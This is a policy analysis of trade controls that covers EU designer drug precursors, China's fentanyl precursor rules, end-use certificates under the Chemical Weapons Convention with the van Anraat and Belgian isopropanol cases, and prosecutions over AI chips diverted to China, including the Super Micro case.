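Designer precursors, chemicals made to avoid the control lists, usually have no recognised lawful use, so traffickers cannot divert them from ordinary trade and must order them from a willing manufacturer.

Substitutes for controlled precursors appeared in Europe around 2010. The best-documented series involves BMK, a fragrance ingredient and amphetamine precursor that has been on the EU's strictest list since the 1990s. Traffickers replaced it with a chemical relative called APAAN. The EU listed APAAN in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped. In 2018 another relative, APAA, took its place. Traffickers expected the EU to list APAA too and had a third relative, MAPA, ready. The EU listed both in 2020, then two more relatives in 2022 and 2023.

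The European Commission's figures for all key precursors, the chemicals that contain a drug's core molecule, show how much these substitutes came to matter.

| Year | Designer precursors seized in the EU (tonnes) | Traditional key precursors seized (tonnes) | Designer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 80% |
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 59% |
| 2014 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 45% |
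| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | 87% |
| 2020 | 36.1 | 6.5 | 85% |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | 70% |
| 2022 | 40.8 | 6.8 | 86% |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | 90% |

Seizures of designer precursors fell by 78 per cent in the year after the EU listed APAAN, but by 2018 they had passed their 2013 level. They fell by 54 per cent in the year after the 2020 listings, then passed the 2020 level in 2022. Seizures are an imperfect measure of trade because they also depend on how hard police look. One large find can change a year's figure, and the pandemic may have affected the 2021 figure. Still, the pattern fits the European Commission's explanation that listing a chemical can easily take a year, while a chemist needs less time to produce a new one.

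The 90 per cent share includes designer precursors that the EU has already listed, so it is not the share of seized chemicals that were legal. Some of the listed chemicals remained easy to get because other countries had not yet controlled them. The incidents reported through PICS, in which only 18 of 147 chemicals were under international control, are a better measure of how far traffickers have moved to chemicals outside the treaty.

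Global seizure data also point to substitution. For 2023, governments reported seizing about 100 tonnes of two families of designer precursors, including some chemicals still outside international control, compared with just over 15 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in all forms.

New chemicals are also hard to recognise. Many have no registry number or standard name. Customs officers often carry a handheld device that identifies a powder by comparing its spectrum, the pattern of light it scatters, with a stored library. If the chemical isn't in the library, the device finds no match, and the officer may have no legal ground to hold the parcel. The EU lets member states act against suspicious trade in unlisted chemicals, but few have passed the laws to do so.

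### Listing a family instead of a chemical

When a law lists chemicals one at a time, a related chemical stays legal until somebody adds it to the list. Family scheduling covers a parent chemical and a class of its relatives, including ones nobody has made yet. Traffickers then have to find a chemical outside the class, which should take longer and may make production harder.

A broader version uses a formula with a fixed core and a range of permitted variations. According to the European Commission, no country had yet applied this to precursors. For amphetamine-type drugs, the Commission compared a limited set of variations, covering 110 to 200 chemicals, with a wider set covering 300 to 400.

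The United States, Canada and China already control some precursors as families of related chemicals. In March 2024, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs also added groups of closely related chemicals to Table I, with every member voting in favour. The treaty normally requires evidence that a chemical is used in drug production, but nobody had detected most of these chemicals there. INCB encourages governments to go further in their national laws.

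Evidence that family scheduling works is limited. The European Commission points to the United States, which controlled fentanyl's relatives as a class in February 2018. According to testimony from the Department of Justice, new versions then reached the illicit market much more slowly. That evidence concerns finished drugs, not precursors, and the department had an interest in the policy. The Commission also estimated that its proposals would cut the availability of precursors to drug producers by 60 per cent. Its internal review board asked for a detailed justification, and the Commission responded partly by making the estimate's limitations clearer.

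The cost to lawful trade starts with firms checking their own catalogues. The European Commission expects to add about 30 designer precursors under the existing method, and puts the cost at

30 chemicals × 1.5 hours × 1,200 licensed firms × €35.65 an hour ≈ €1.9 million

Firms must repeat this check whenever the list grows. Listing a whole chemical family reduces the number of repeat checks, but each one may be harder, because a chemist has to decide whether a product belongs to the family instead of looking up its name.

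Research laboratories face a different burden. Under the current EU rules, they need a licence even for a few grams of a chemical that has no commercial use, and in some member states getting one takes up to three months. Of 15 firms that told the European Commission's consultants that the designer-precursor trade had harmed lawful business, six said it had made research on new chemicals harder or more expensive. The sample is small and the firms chose to respond, but it shows that researchers bear the burden when a rule covers chemicals that nobody sells yet.

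Family scheduling therefore burdens industry least when the chemicals have no lawful market. Applying the same rule to solvents and acids would be much more burdensome. Lawful industries in the EU use 10.6 million tonnes of listed precursors a year, while authorities recorded incidents involving about 541 tonnes in 2023, or about one tonne for every 20,000 used lawfully. A rule that treated every chemical relative of a common solvent as suspect would mostly affect lawful manufacturers.

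In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would ban certain designer precursors and speed up the listing of new chemicals, according to eucrim's *Fight against Drugs*. The Commission had considered letting laboratories notify the authorities of small research quantities instead of applying for a licence. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in June 2026 (Bąkowski, 2026, *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*). Meanwhile the EU has kept adding chemicals by name. Nine more came under control on 18 September 2026, eight of them linked to a group of stimulants called synthetic cathinones, according to the EU's drugs agency (EUDA, 2026).

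### What China has controlled, and when

China is the most important country here because it leads the world in chemical sales and is the main source of the precursors that Mexican groups turn into fentanyl. It used to supply the finished drug. *Illicit Fentanyl And China's Role* (Barrios and Senger, 2026), an analysis for the US Congress, reports that 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017 came from China. After China controlled fentanyl and its relatives as a class in 2019, almost none arrived directly from China, and the trade shifted to precursors for laboratories in other countries, mainly Mexico.

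On 1 September 2024 China began controlling whole families of amphetamine-type precursors, including groups that the UN had listed only in part. It also began controlling three fentanyl precursors that had been under international control since November 2022, so traffickers had nearly two years in which China's rules lagged behind the treaty's.

Export permits for the United States, Mexico and Canada came next, covering 13 fentanyl precursors from November 2025, 16 from May 2026 and 18 from 22 September 2026.

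On the same day as the September additions, China's narcotics commission issued a warning about two other chemicals, medetomidine and tartaric acid. It had issued a similar warning about eight chemicals in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China warns against diversion of two chemicals for narcotics production* (2026). These warnings do not impose a permit requirement, but they make it harder for a supplier to claim later that it did not know a chemical was at risk of misuse. China Daily's *Misuse of two chemicals in drugs flagged* (2026) reports that, under a 2019 notice, prosecutors can charge as an accomplice anyone who knowingly supplies unlisted chemicals for drug production.

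China's Ministry of Public Security reported in May 2026 that, since 2025, police had solved 29 cases involving precursors and similar substances, arrested 157 suspects and seized 27.7 tonnes of unlisted precursor chemicals. That is nearly a tonne per case, so police were catching more than small-time dealers. But without an estimate of the whole trade, these figures don't show how much of it continued.

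### Sellers who stayed online

The list of permitted exports does little to restrain a company that never applies for a permit. In *The Storefront Loophole*, a C4ADS study, Latham (2026) found nine Chinese chemical companies still advertising on three US-registered wholesale marketplaces after the US government had acted against them. The US Treasury had sanctioned five of them in 2023 for their part in the drug trade, US prosecutors had indicted two others, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had seized the web domains of the remaining two.

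Their advertisements included 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor. Governments stopped a three-tonne diversion of it in March 2025. Some listings offered finished drugs. The advertisements also included email addresses and phone numbers, so customers could still find a seller whose website was gone. A seller whose domain is seized therefore loses little more than the website.

US law already forbids American companies to deal with the five sanctioned sellers, and Latham argues that hosting their advertisements may break it. That law needs to be enforced. No comparable ban covers the indicted companies or those that only lost their domains, so a new law is needed to give marketplaces a clear duty to remove their advertisements.

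An advertisement does not prove a sale, since some listings may be old and some sellers may take the money and send nothing. But a marketplace can easily compare its sellers with a public list of sanctioned names, and more than two years later these three marketplaces had either not done so or not acted on the result. In 2024, INCB began work on software that searches online markets for suspicious postings, which could help governments find such sellers without waiting for the platforms.

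### Did the supply of drugs fall?

Nobody records how much of an illegal drug reaches its users, so researchers rely on signs such as price, purity, arrests and hospital admissions, each of which can mislead. Arrests, for example, rise when police work harder, even if the supply has not changed.

The clearest success came in the United States in 1995, when the DEA shut down two companies that supplied more than half the precursors used to make the country's methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects in *The War on Drugs* (2009), drawing much of their data from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions and felony arrests for methamphetamine both fell by half. Crimes such as theft and assault did not fall substantially.

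The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. The link to the closure is convincing because the changes began suddenly, and few other causes could triple a price and then disappear. The two companies did not come back, so the quick recovery shows that other suppliers replaced them.

Later US rules had smaller or less even effects. Petruželka and Barták summarise work by Cunningham and Liu, who measured methamphetamine arrests around changes in federal rules and used heroin arrests as a comparison. Rules on chemicals used by large producers reduced arrests, though arrests later rebounded, while rules on chemicals used by small producers had no effect. This is probably because small laboratories made too little of the total supply for their losses to affect most users.

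In the 2000s, states also began to limit sales of cold medicine. Dobkin, Nicosia and a colleague compared states that introduced limits at different times, and found that the limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. They found no change in arrests for drug possession. Users seem to have switched to methamphetamine made elsewhere, probably across the border. An Australian study by Mazerolle and colleagues similarly found that production fell but possession did not under a system that tracked pharmacy sales electronically.

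Canadian results were worse. Callaghan and colleagues found that some precursor rules made no difference to hospital admissions for methamphetamine, and that admissions rose after others. They attributed this to the rules driving out small producers and leaving the market to criminal organisations that were better at evading controls.

Petruželka and Barták tested for the same shift in the Czech Republic, using monthly data on arrests and hospital cases from 2004 to 2016. Because the government had tightened its rules gradually, there was no single date on which to look for an effect. They therefore used structural break analysis, in which the data determine the dates. The model is

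yₜ = μⱼ + uₜ

where yₜ is the number of arrests in month t, μⱼ is the average level during period j, and uₜ is what the average does not explain. The software tests whether one average fits the whole series. If it does not, the software looks for the dates that divide the series into periods with the smallest unexplained remainder, with a penalty for adding too many.

Methamphetamine arrests of foreign nationals rose to a higher level in June 2009 and again in January 2013. Arrests of Vietnamese nationals rose in March 2010 and December 2012. Petruželka and Barták concluded that the rules had plausibly pushed the market towards organised and foreign groups, as larger laboratories replaced small "kitchen" ones. Total arrests and hospital cases did not fall. Both rose during 2013, but the police made drug markets a priority that year, so the rise is little evidence of what the precursor rules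 did.

The study's main weakness is that the arrest records for 2009 were missing, so Petruželka and Barták estimated them statistically. The tighter rules began that year, and the June 2009 break falls within it. The study also had no comparison country, although hospital heroin cases fell from mid-2010, which makes a general rise in drug harm less likely. The finding that the rules did not reduce supply is fairly secure, while the claim that they changed who ran the market is plausible but depends more on timing.

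### Fentanyl since 2023

Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed 77,695 people in the United States in the year to June 2023. Barrios and Senger estimate that they killed about 37,393 in 2025, 52 per cent fewer. If precursor controls caused even half of that decline, their effect on deaths would be far larger than any effect reported in the methamphetamine studies.

*Did the Illicit Fentanyl Trade Experience a Supply Shock?*, a January 2026 paper in *Science*, argues that a fentanyl shortage may have contributed substantially to the fall in US overdose deaths. It compares trends and has no control group. Fentanyl seized in the United States became less pure, the number of seizures fell, and Reddit users wrote more often about a "drought". Deaths in Canada fell at about the same time, despite different drug policies. A cause shared by both countries probably lies further up the supply chain,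 and the paper suggests Chinese action against precursors as one possibility.

Sceptics attribute the fall in deaths more to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, to wider access to treatment, and to the earlier deaths of many of the people most at risk. They can also point out that deaths were still rising in several western states in early 2024, when they were already falling across much of the East. A shortage that began in China or Mexico should have reached the whole country, although existing stocks and separate trafficking networks could have delayed it in some places.

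The timing of China's measures also casts doubt on whether precursor controls caused the shortage. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023. China's family-wide controls came in September 2024 and its export restrictions in November 2025, so neither can have started the decline. An earlier, less public crackdown might have started it, but the main public sign of one is a warning notice from November 2023, which is also slightly too late. The evidence for a shortage is stronger than the evidence that precursor controls caused it, though the later measures may still have helped to prolong the shortage.

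### Why some effects lasted

The table sets the immediate effect of each control beside what followed.

| Control | Immediate effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US closure of two suppliers, 1995 | Price tripled; arrests fell by half | Price recovered in 4 months, arrests in about 18 |
| US state limits on medicine sales | 36% fewer laboratories | No change in possession arrests |
| Czech limits on medicines, from 2009 | Producers stopped relying on local pharmacies | Medicines came from other countries; larger laboratories appeared |
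| EU listing of APAAN, 2013 | Seizures of designer precursors fell by 78% | Seizures passed their old level by 2018 |
| China's class control of fentanyl, 2019 | Direct shipments to the United States almost ended | Production continued, chiefly in Mexico |

The size of the effect depended mostly on how concentrated the supply was. Closing two companies worked in 1995 because they sold more than half the precursors. The medicine rules affected thousands of small buyers, who together supplied too small a share of the market for users to notice the loss.

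How long a control's effect lasted depended on how quickly traffickers could find another source. Petruželka and Barták cite a review of earlier studies that attributed failures to alternative precursors or imported methamphetamine. A rule that covers only one country or one chemical gives traffickers a reason to buy from neighbouring countries or switch chemicals. Rules that cover more countries and whole families of chemicals should therefore work for longer, though nobody has yet measured how much longer for precursors.

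Controls lasted longest when traffickers could shift the drug supply elsewhere instead of having to violate them. China's 2019 rule was still working in 2025, perhaps partly because traffickers could make fentanyl in Mexico and had little need to smuggle it out of China. The US limits on medicines reduced the number of home laboratories, sparing neighbours toxic fumes and fires, and kept working because the drug supply had moved elsewhere.

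Precursor controls burden lawful users for longer than they disrupt traffickers. The European Commission cites a 2025 paper by Benjamin Blemings and Scott Cunningham, *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor controls*, for the view that such measures affect illegal trade for a limited time and lawful trade permanently. The effect on lawful trade is not always permanent, since New Zealand relaxed its rules, but governments rarely remove a chemical from the list once traffickers have moved on.

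If a precursor shortage caused the fall in fentanyl deaths, that shortage has already lasted longer than the 1995 shock. Deaths in 2025 were still less than half their peak, two years after they began to fall. One possible reason is that fentanyl producers rely heavily on a single country for their chemicals, much as American methamphetamine producers once relied on two companies. If so, the shortage will probably end when chemical makers in another country take over the trade.

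## How much is an end-use certificate for chemicals worth?

Some weapon precursors can be exported to a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention only if that country's government, and not just the company buying them, signs the end-use certificate. The convention, which bans chemical weapons, took effect on 29 April 1997. At the end of 2024 it had 193 members, and Egypt, Israel and North Korea were among the few states that had not joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects members' chemical plants and collects their trade figures.

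### Three schedules

The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, by the risk they pose and how much lawful industry needs them. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by OPCW staff members Rautenbach and Kumar, explains the trade rules. The 2023 figures in the table come from the organisation's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
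| Lawful use | Little or none | Some, in modest quantities | Often large-scale |
| Examples | Sarin, mustard gas | Thiodiglycol, for textile dyeing | Phosgene, for plastics |
| Trade between members | Only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with 30 days' notice | Allowed, with yearly declarations | Allowed, with yearly declarations |
| Sales to non-members | Banned | Banned since April 2000 | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
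| Declared trade, 2023 | 29 transfers | 9,336 tonnes | 569,311 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 ban has exceptions for some weak mixtures and for consumer goods packed for retail sale. For the convention's first three years, members could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members with an end-use certificate. The treaty's drafters therefore accepted certificates as a lasting safeguard for phosgene but only a temporary one for thiodiglycol.

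### Who signs, and who checks

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires an end-use certificate to state that the chemicals will serve only purposes the treaty allows and that nobody will pass them on. The certificate must also give the chemicals' types and quantities, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. OPCW's *End-Use Certificates for Transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 Chemicals* (1998) settled that the "competent government authority" of the non-member state must issue it, so a letter from the buying company alone is not enough.

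The exporting government checks the certificate before shipment. In Britain, the exporter must submit it with the licence application, and officials normally accept only undertakings dated within six months of that application, according to the UK government's *End user certificate for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 chemicals*. The US Department of Commerce has published a list of the foreign agencies authorised to issue certificates, which helps officials spot a certificate from an office that does not exist.

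The treaty provides for no check on the buyer after delivery. It requires the exporting state to take "the necessary measures" to ensure peaceful use, but the certificate is the only measure it specifies. OPCW inspectors visit declared plants in member states, not buyers in states outside the treaty. Within member states, Schedule 3 inspections cover plants that make the chemicals, not factories that only buy them. In 2024 inspectors visited 10 of the 374 Schedule 3 sites open to inspection.

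Few shipments now need a certificate. For 2023, seven members declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members. Members are supposed to control the chemicals through their own laws, so the treaty requires no certificate for trade among them. But OPCW (2025) found that, as of July 2025, 27 members had no law to implement the treaty and another 36 had laws covering only part of it. A sale to one of those countries may be less safe than a certified sale to a careful government outside the treaty.

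### When two countries' figures disagree

In place of certificates, members declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they imported from and exported to each country in the previous calendar year. The OPCW compares the exporter's figure with the importer's and counts a discrepancy when they differ by more than a threshold, which ranges from 1 kilogram for BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2, to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

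The declarations for 2023 showed 1,613 transfers between members, of which 807 were above the threshold. The declared figures disagreed for 567 of those (70 per cent), involving 89 countries. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 mismatches out of 817 (71 per cent) for 2019, so the rate barely changed in four years.

OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains how honest countries produce these gaps. Clerks enter litres as kilograms, or read "1,500 tonnes" as fifteen hundred tonnes when the comma is a decimal point and the figure means one and a half. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a mismatch in both years. Officials may name a country that the goods only passed through, or may not know about a shipment that entered a free port.

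National rules also differ. Suppose three firms in one country each export 0.8 tonnes of a chemical to the same buyer, and the declaration threshold is one tonne. If their government applies the threshold to each firm, it declares nothing, while the importing country correctly declares 2.4 tonnes. Mixtures also cause mismatches. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture that has its own registry number, while the importer declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The OPCW's comparison then shows three discrepancies, although the ingredients add up to 58 tonnes.

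With so many innocent mismatches, a real diversion would be hard to pick out. The OPCW writes to both governments, and either can reply that it checked its records and found no error, which leaves the mismatch unexplained. In October 2024, officials from 16 countries met in Madrid to share ways of resolving mismatches (OPCW, 2025).

The comparison is also slow. Declarations are due 90 days after the year ends, so a shipment from January 2023 might first appear at the end of March 2024. In 2024 only 76 of the 102 countries that sent declarations met the deadline.

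Schedule 1 figures match far better. Both governments had reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. These transfers are easier to track because there are few of them, but both sides must also report each one at least 30 days in advance. That rule resembles the pre-export notifications for drug precursors, and it leaves much less room for confusion over dates, units and thresholds than a yearly total does.

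Non-members send the OPCW no declarations, so it has no importers' figures to compare with exporters' figures for the trade that certificates cover. It compares the two only for trade that needs no certificate.

### A mustard gas precursor for Iraq

Between April 1984 and August 1988 a Dutch businessman, Frans van Anraat, bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan. He supplied it to Iraq through companies in several countries, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). Iraq made it into mustard gas, which it used against Iran and its own Kurdish population. The Dutch appeal court found that other suppliers had stopped by 1984, many of them under international pressure, and that from 1985 Iraq depended completely on van Anraat. Iraq had even fewer suppliers than the American methamphetamine makers who relied on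 two companies in 1995, so stopping van Anraat could have had a large effect.

No end-use certificate existed under the convention, because the treaty opened for signature only in 1993. A certificate might not have stopped the trade anyway, because van Anraat used companies in several countries, and one of them could have named a harmless buyer.

Investigators worked out the scale of the trade years after the attacks, tracing 20 shipments paid for under three letters of credit. *Rechtbank 's-Gravenhage, 16-12-2010, BR5088* (2011), a Hague District Court ruling on van Anraat's profits, also draws on data from UN weapons inspectors and on a 1995 disclosure that put Iraq's total thiodiglycol imports in the 1980s at 3,225 tonnes.

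In December 2005 the district court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, it acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009. Prosecutors also sought about €1.1 million, their estimate of his profits from thiodiglycol.

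### Syria before and after it joined

Syria acceded to the convention on 14 September 2013 and became bound by it a month later (OPCW 2026). Until then, member states could sell Syria Schedule 3 chemicals if its government certified their use. That government was running a chemical weapons programme and could have issued a certificate that included every required detail but stated a false end use. The exporting government would have had little means of finding out.

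Syria's conduct as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that an end-use certificate from Syria would have been worth little. Syria amended its first declaration of its weapons programme 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and six warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems that OPCW staff had raised were still unresolved. The omissions came to light because membership obliged Syria to declare its programme and let inspectors in, and an end-use certificate requires neither.

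Once Syria had joined, the treaty no longer required a certificate for Schedule 3 sales, though EU sanctions required licences for some chemicals. In 2019 three campaign groups asked prosecutors in Belgium and Germany to investigate a 2014 shipment to Syria of chemicals that could be used to make either medicines or weapons. According to TRIAL International's *German and Belgian prosecutors urged to shed light on exports* (2019), customs authorities in both countries had told the groups that they did not know about the exports. The complaint does not prove an offence, but the replies suggest that neither authority had been tracking the goods.

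### Belgian isopropanol

Isopropanol is a common solvent and disinfectant that can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin. It is not on the convention's schedules, so the convention's certificates and declarations do not cover it. But since September 2013, EU sanctions have required a licence to export concentrated isopropanol to Syria.

Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) reports that Belgian customs summoned three firms over 24 shipments to Syria and Lebanon between May 2014 and December 2016. The firms were the chemical wholesaler AAE Chemie Trading and two companies that handled customs work and transport. They had exported 165 tonnes of isopropanol, including 96 tonnes to Syria, and 317 tonnes of other solvents without the required licences.

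The firms had no licence, and no official reviewed the buyer. Interior minister Jan Jambon told lawmakers that customs declarations had falsely indicated that the goods needed no licence, according to VRT NWS's *How did Belgian companies flout embargo against Syria?*. The firms said they had not known about the requirement and that customs' information system was out of date. They also said that customs had scanned every export to Syria and refused none. If so, officers looked at each cargo without noticing the missing licence. VRT NWS's *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria* reports that customs discovered the exports only after the chemicals had reached Syria.

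The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belgian firms prosecuted over Syria chemical exports* traces the investigation to the Dutch authorities, so it appears to have started with a tip from abroad. Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, found the trade independently in UN Comtrade, a public database of countries' trade statistics. Belgium was the only EU country that still reported exports of propanol or isopropanol to Syria after the sanctions began. The database combines the two chemicals under one code, but it was still detailed enough to reveal the trade.

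A Belgian licence could achieve little alone. In the same data, all countries together had reported about 1,280 tonnes of exports to Syria under that code since 2014, more than half from the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon. Belgium's 96 tonnes were about 7.5 per cent of the total. Some of the Lebanese exports may have been Belgian goods, since the firms also sent 69 tonnes to Lebanon.

In February 2019 an Antwerp court fined the three firms a total of about €921,000 but suspended all except €200,000 of it, according to *Belgium* (2019), a note by the law firm Duane Morris. The court gave the wholesaler's manager a suspended four-month sentence and a manager of the other two firms 12 months in custody. Duane Morris also reports a similar case in which a Rotterdam court convicted a manager who had exported 128,000 litres of acetone to Syria in breach of the sanctions. The court imposed a suspended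 three-month sentence and 180 hours of community service. It acquitted the company because the company had closed down before prosecutors brought the case.

### What a signature adds

The Belgian prosecutors had to prove only that licences were missing, not that anyone had made sarin. Customs had no sign of sarin production and believed that the isopropanol had gone to the paint industry, to customers who had been buying it for a decade. In van Anraat's case, prosecutors had no broken promise to rely on, so they had to link the shipments to gas attacks and prove what the seller knew. The first conviction came 17 years after the last shipment. A certificate makes a prosecution simpler because it records a commitment that a court can compare with what happened. Reselling the goods, for example, would be a breach whatever the new owner did with them.

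An end-use certificate also gives officials a quantity and an address to check. If a plastics plant's certificate states 500 tonnes of phosgene a year and the plant can use only 50, the exporting government can refuse the sale. Someone has to check, though, and the Belgian figures were public before campaigners thought to look for them.

But the paint makers in Syria could have signed honest certificates and resold the isopropanol a year later. To detect the resale, an official would have had to visit the buyer with the Syrian government's consent and examine its stocks and sales. US officials attempt such visits to buyers of AI chips, but the treaty does not require them for chemicals sold with an end-use certificate.

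## How do AI chips reach buyers who are barred from them?

AI chips usually reach barred buyers through a company in a third country that is allowed to buy them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* how a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, sends them on to China and then disappears. Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with thiodiglycol in much the same way, through companies in several countries.

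### Who checks a sale

The strictest check is the export licence, because officials review the named end user before the goods leave. Until recently, a smuggler could avoid it by declaring a destination that required no licence. In a Los Angeles case described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors said neither required a licence at the time. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring licences for exports to both countries.

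When a sale needs no licence, the seller has to judge the buyer. A server maker's compliance staff can ask who will use the machines, but a reseller can only pass on what its customer has promised. The diamond industry's invoice warranty has the same weakness. The seller also loses the order if it refuses a buyer it doubts.

Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to stop all smuggling and that the aim should be to break up large rings.

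The agency has few people abroad to do this. A single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia, where most of the known smuggling routes run, according to the Atlantic Council's 2025 opinion article *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. Even at two visits a week, one officer could see only about 100 sites a year, and AI chips are not the only controlled goods in the region.

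US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* summarises an August 2025 Reuters report based on two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Agents used the trackers only in selected shipments under investigation, and Reuters could not establish how many. Installing a tracker requires a warrant or the company's consent. Nvidia replied that it does not put secret trackers in its products, which is consistent with the report that the authorities hid them. A tracker shows where a shipment goes even if its papers are false, but agents have to suspect the shipment first.

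### The Super Micro servers

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia chips into servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, one of its founders; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations.

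Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly prepared false records naming the company as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the sales. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the company, which allegedly repackaged them and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

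Two inspections should have exposed the diversion. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer's stock and counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the team counted non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. In December 2025 Sun and others allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

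The replica servers passed a simple count of stock, just as the Indian capsules without pseudoephedrine would have passed a mass balance. A laboratory test exposed the capsules. To detect the replicas, an inspector would have had to switch some on or check the chips inside.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, a court filing showed on 9 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and told Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators.

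The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes diversion on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao.

### Other prosecutions

Most of the other cases are smaller, but they also start with a company that appeared to be a lawful buyer. The US figures in the table come from *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis 2026), which summarizes Justice Department releases. The Taiwanese figures come from EconoTimes.

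| Case | Alleged route | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | $510 million | Servers that reached China in about three weeks |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur | $300 million | The whole scheme |
| Hao Global, Texas | Overseas from a US supplier, under false descriptions | $160 million | Chips exported or held back before export |
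| Janford Realtor, Florida | Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million | Payments received from China |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Taiwan to China | 130 servers | Servers in the scheme, of which 74 allegedly entered China |

Janford had the name of an estate agency but had never completed a property deal, according to prosecutors. It allegedly exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips before agents stopped another 50 H200s. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of Earthmade's owner in the newest of the American cases.

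In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. Singaporean authorities raided more than 20 locations in early 2025 and charged three people with falsifying paperwork for chips officially bound for Malaysia. Senator Cotton's office (2026) lists that case in a letter urging the Commerce Department to adopt technical safeguards.

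Dennis adds the four US figures together and gets about $974 million. That total mixes payments, whole schemes and attempted exports, so it is not the value of chips that reached China. In the Texas case, for example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 chips of Nvidia's H100 model as having reached China, based on a plea deal. At $25,000 each, the price implied by other cases on Epoch AI's list, they would be worth

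1,776 × $25,000 = $44.4 million

or little more than a quarter of the $160 million.

### What public records reveal

Chinese buyers sometimes publish their purchases, because trading in these chips is not illegal in China. Kondi used government procurement records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. They were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The buyers usually got the chips as part of larger contracts, from companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

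Kondi also used trade data from 2023 to 2025 to identify 50 shipments of restricted processors that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. The total must be much larger, because Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and the procurement search covered only about six months.

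John Costello of WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, found a similar trade in more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. Costello (2026) identified 374 companies in the supply network and found notices naming restricted Nvidia models years after the controls began. The controls caused shortages but did not end purchases. A single notice may show only that a unit wanted a chip, but repeated notices over several years suggest that suppliers could deliver.

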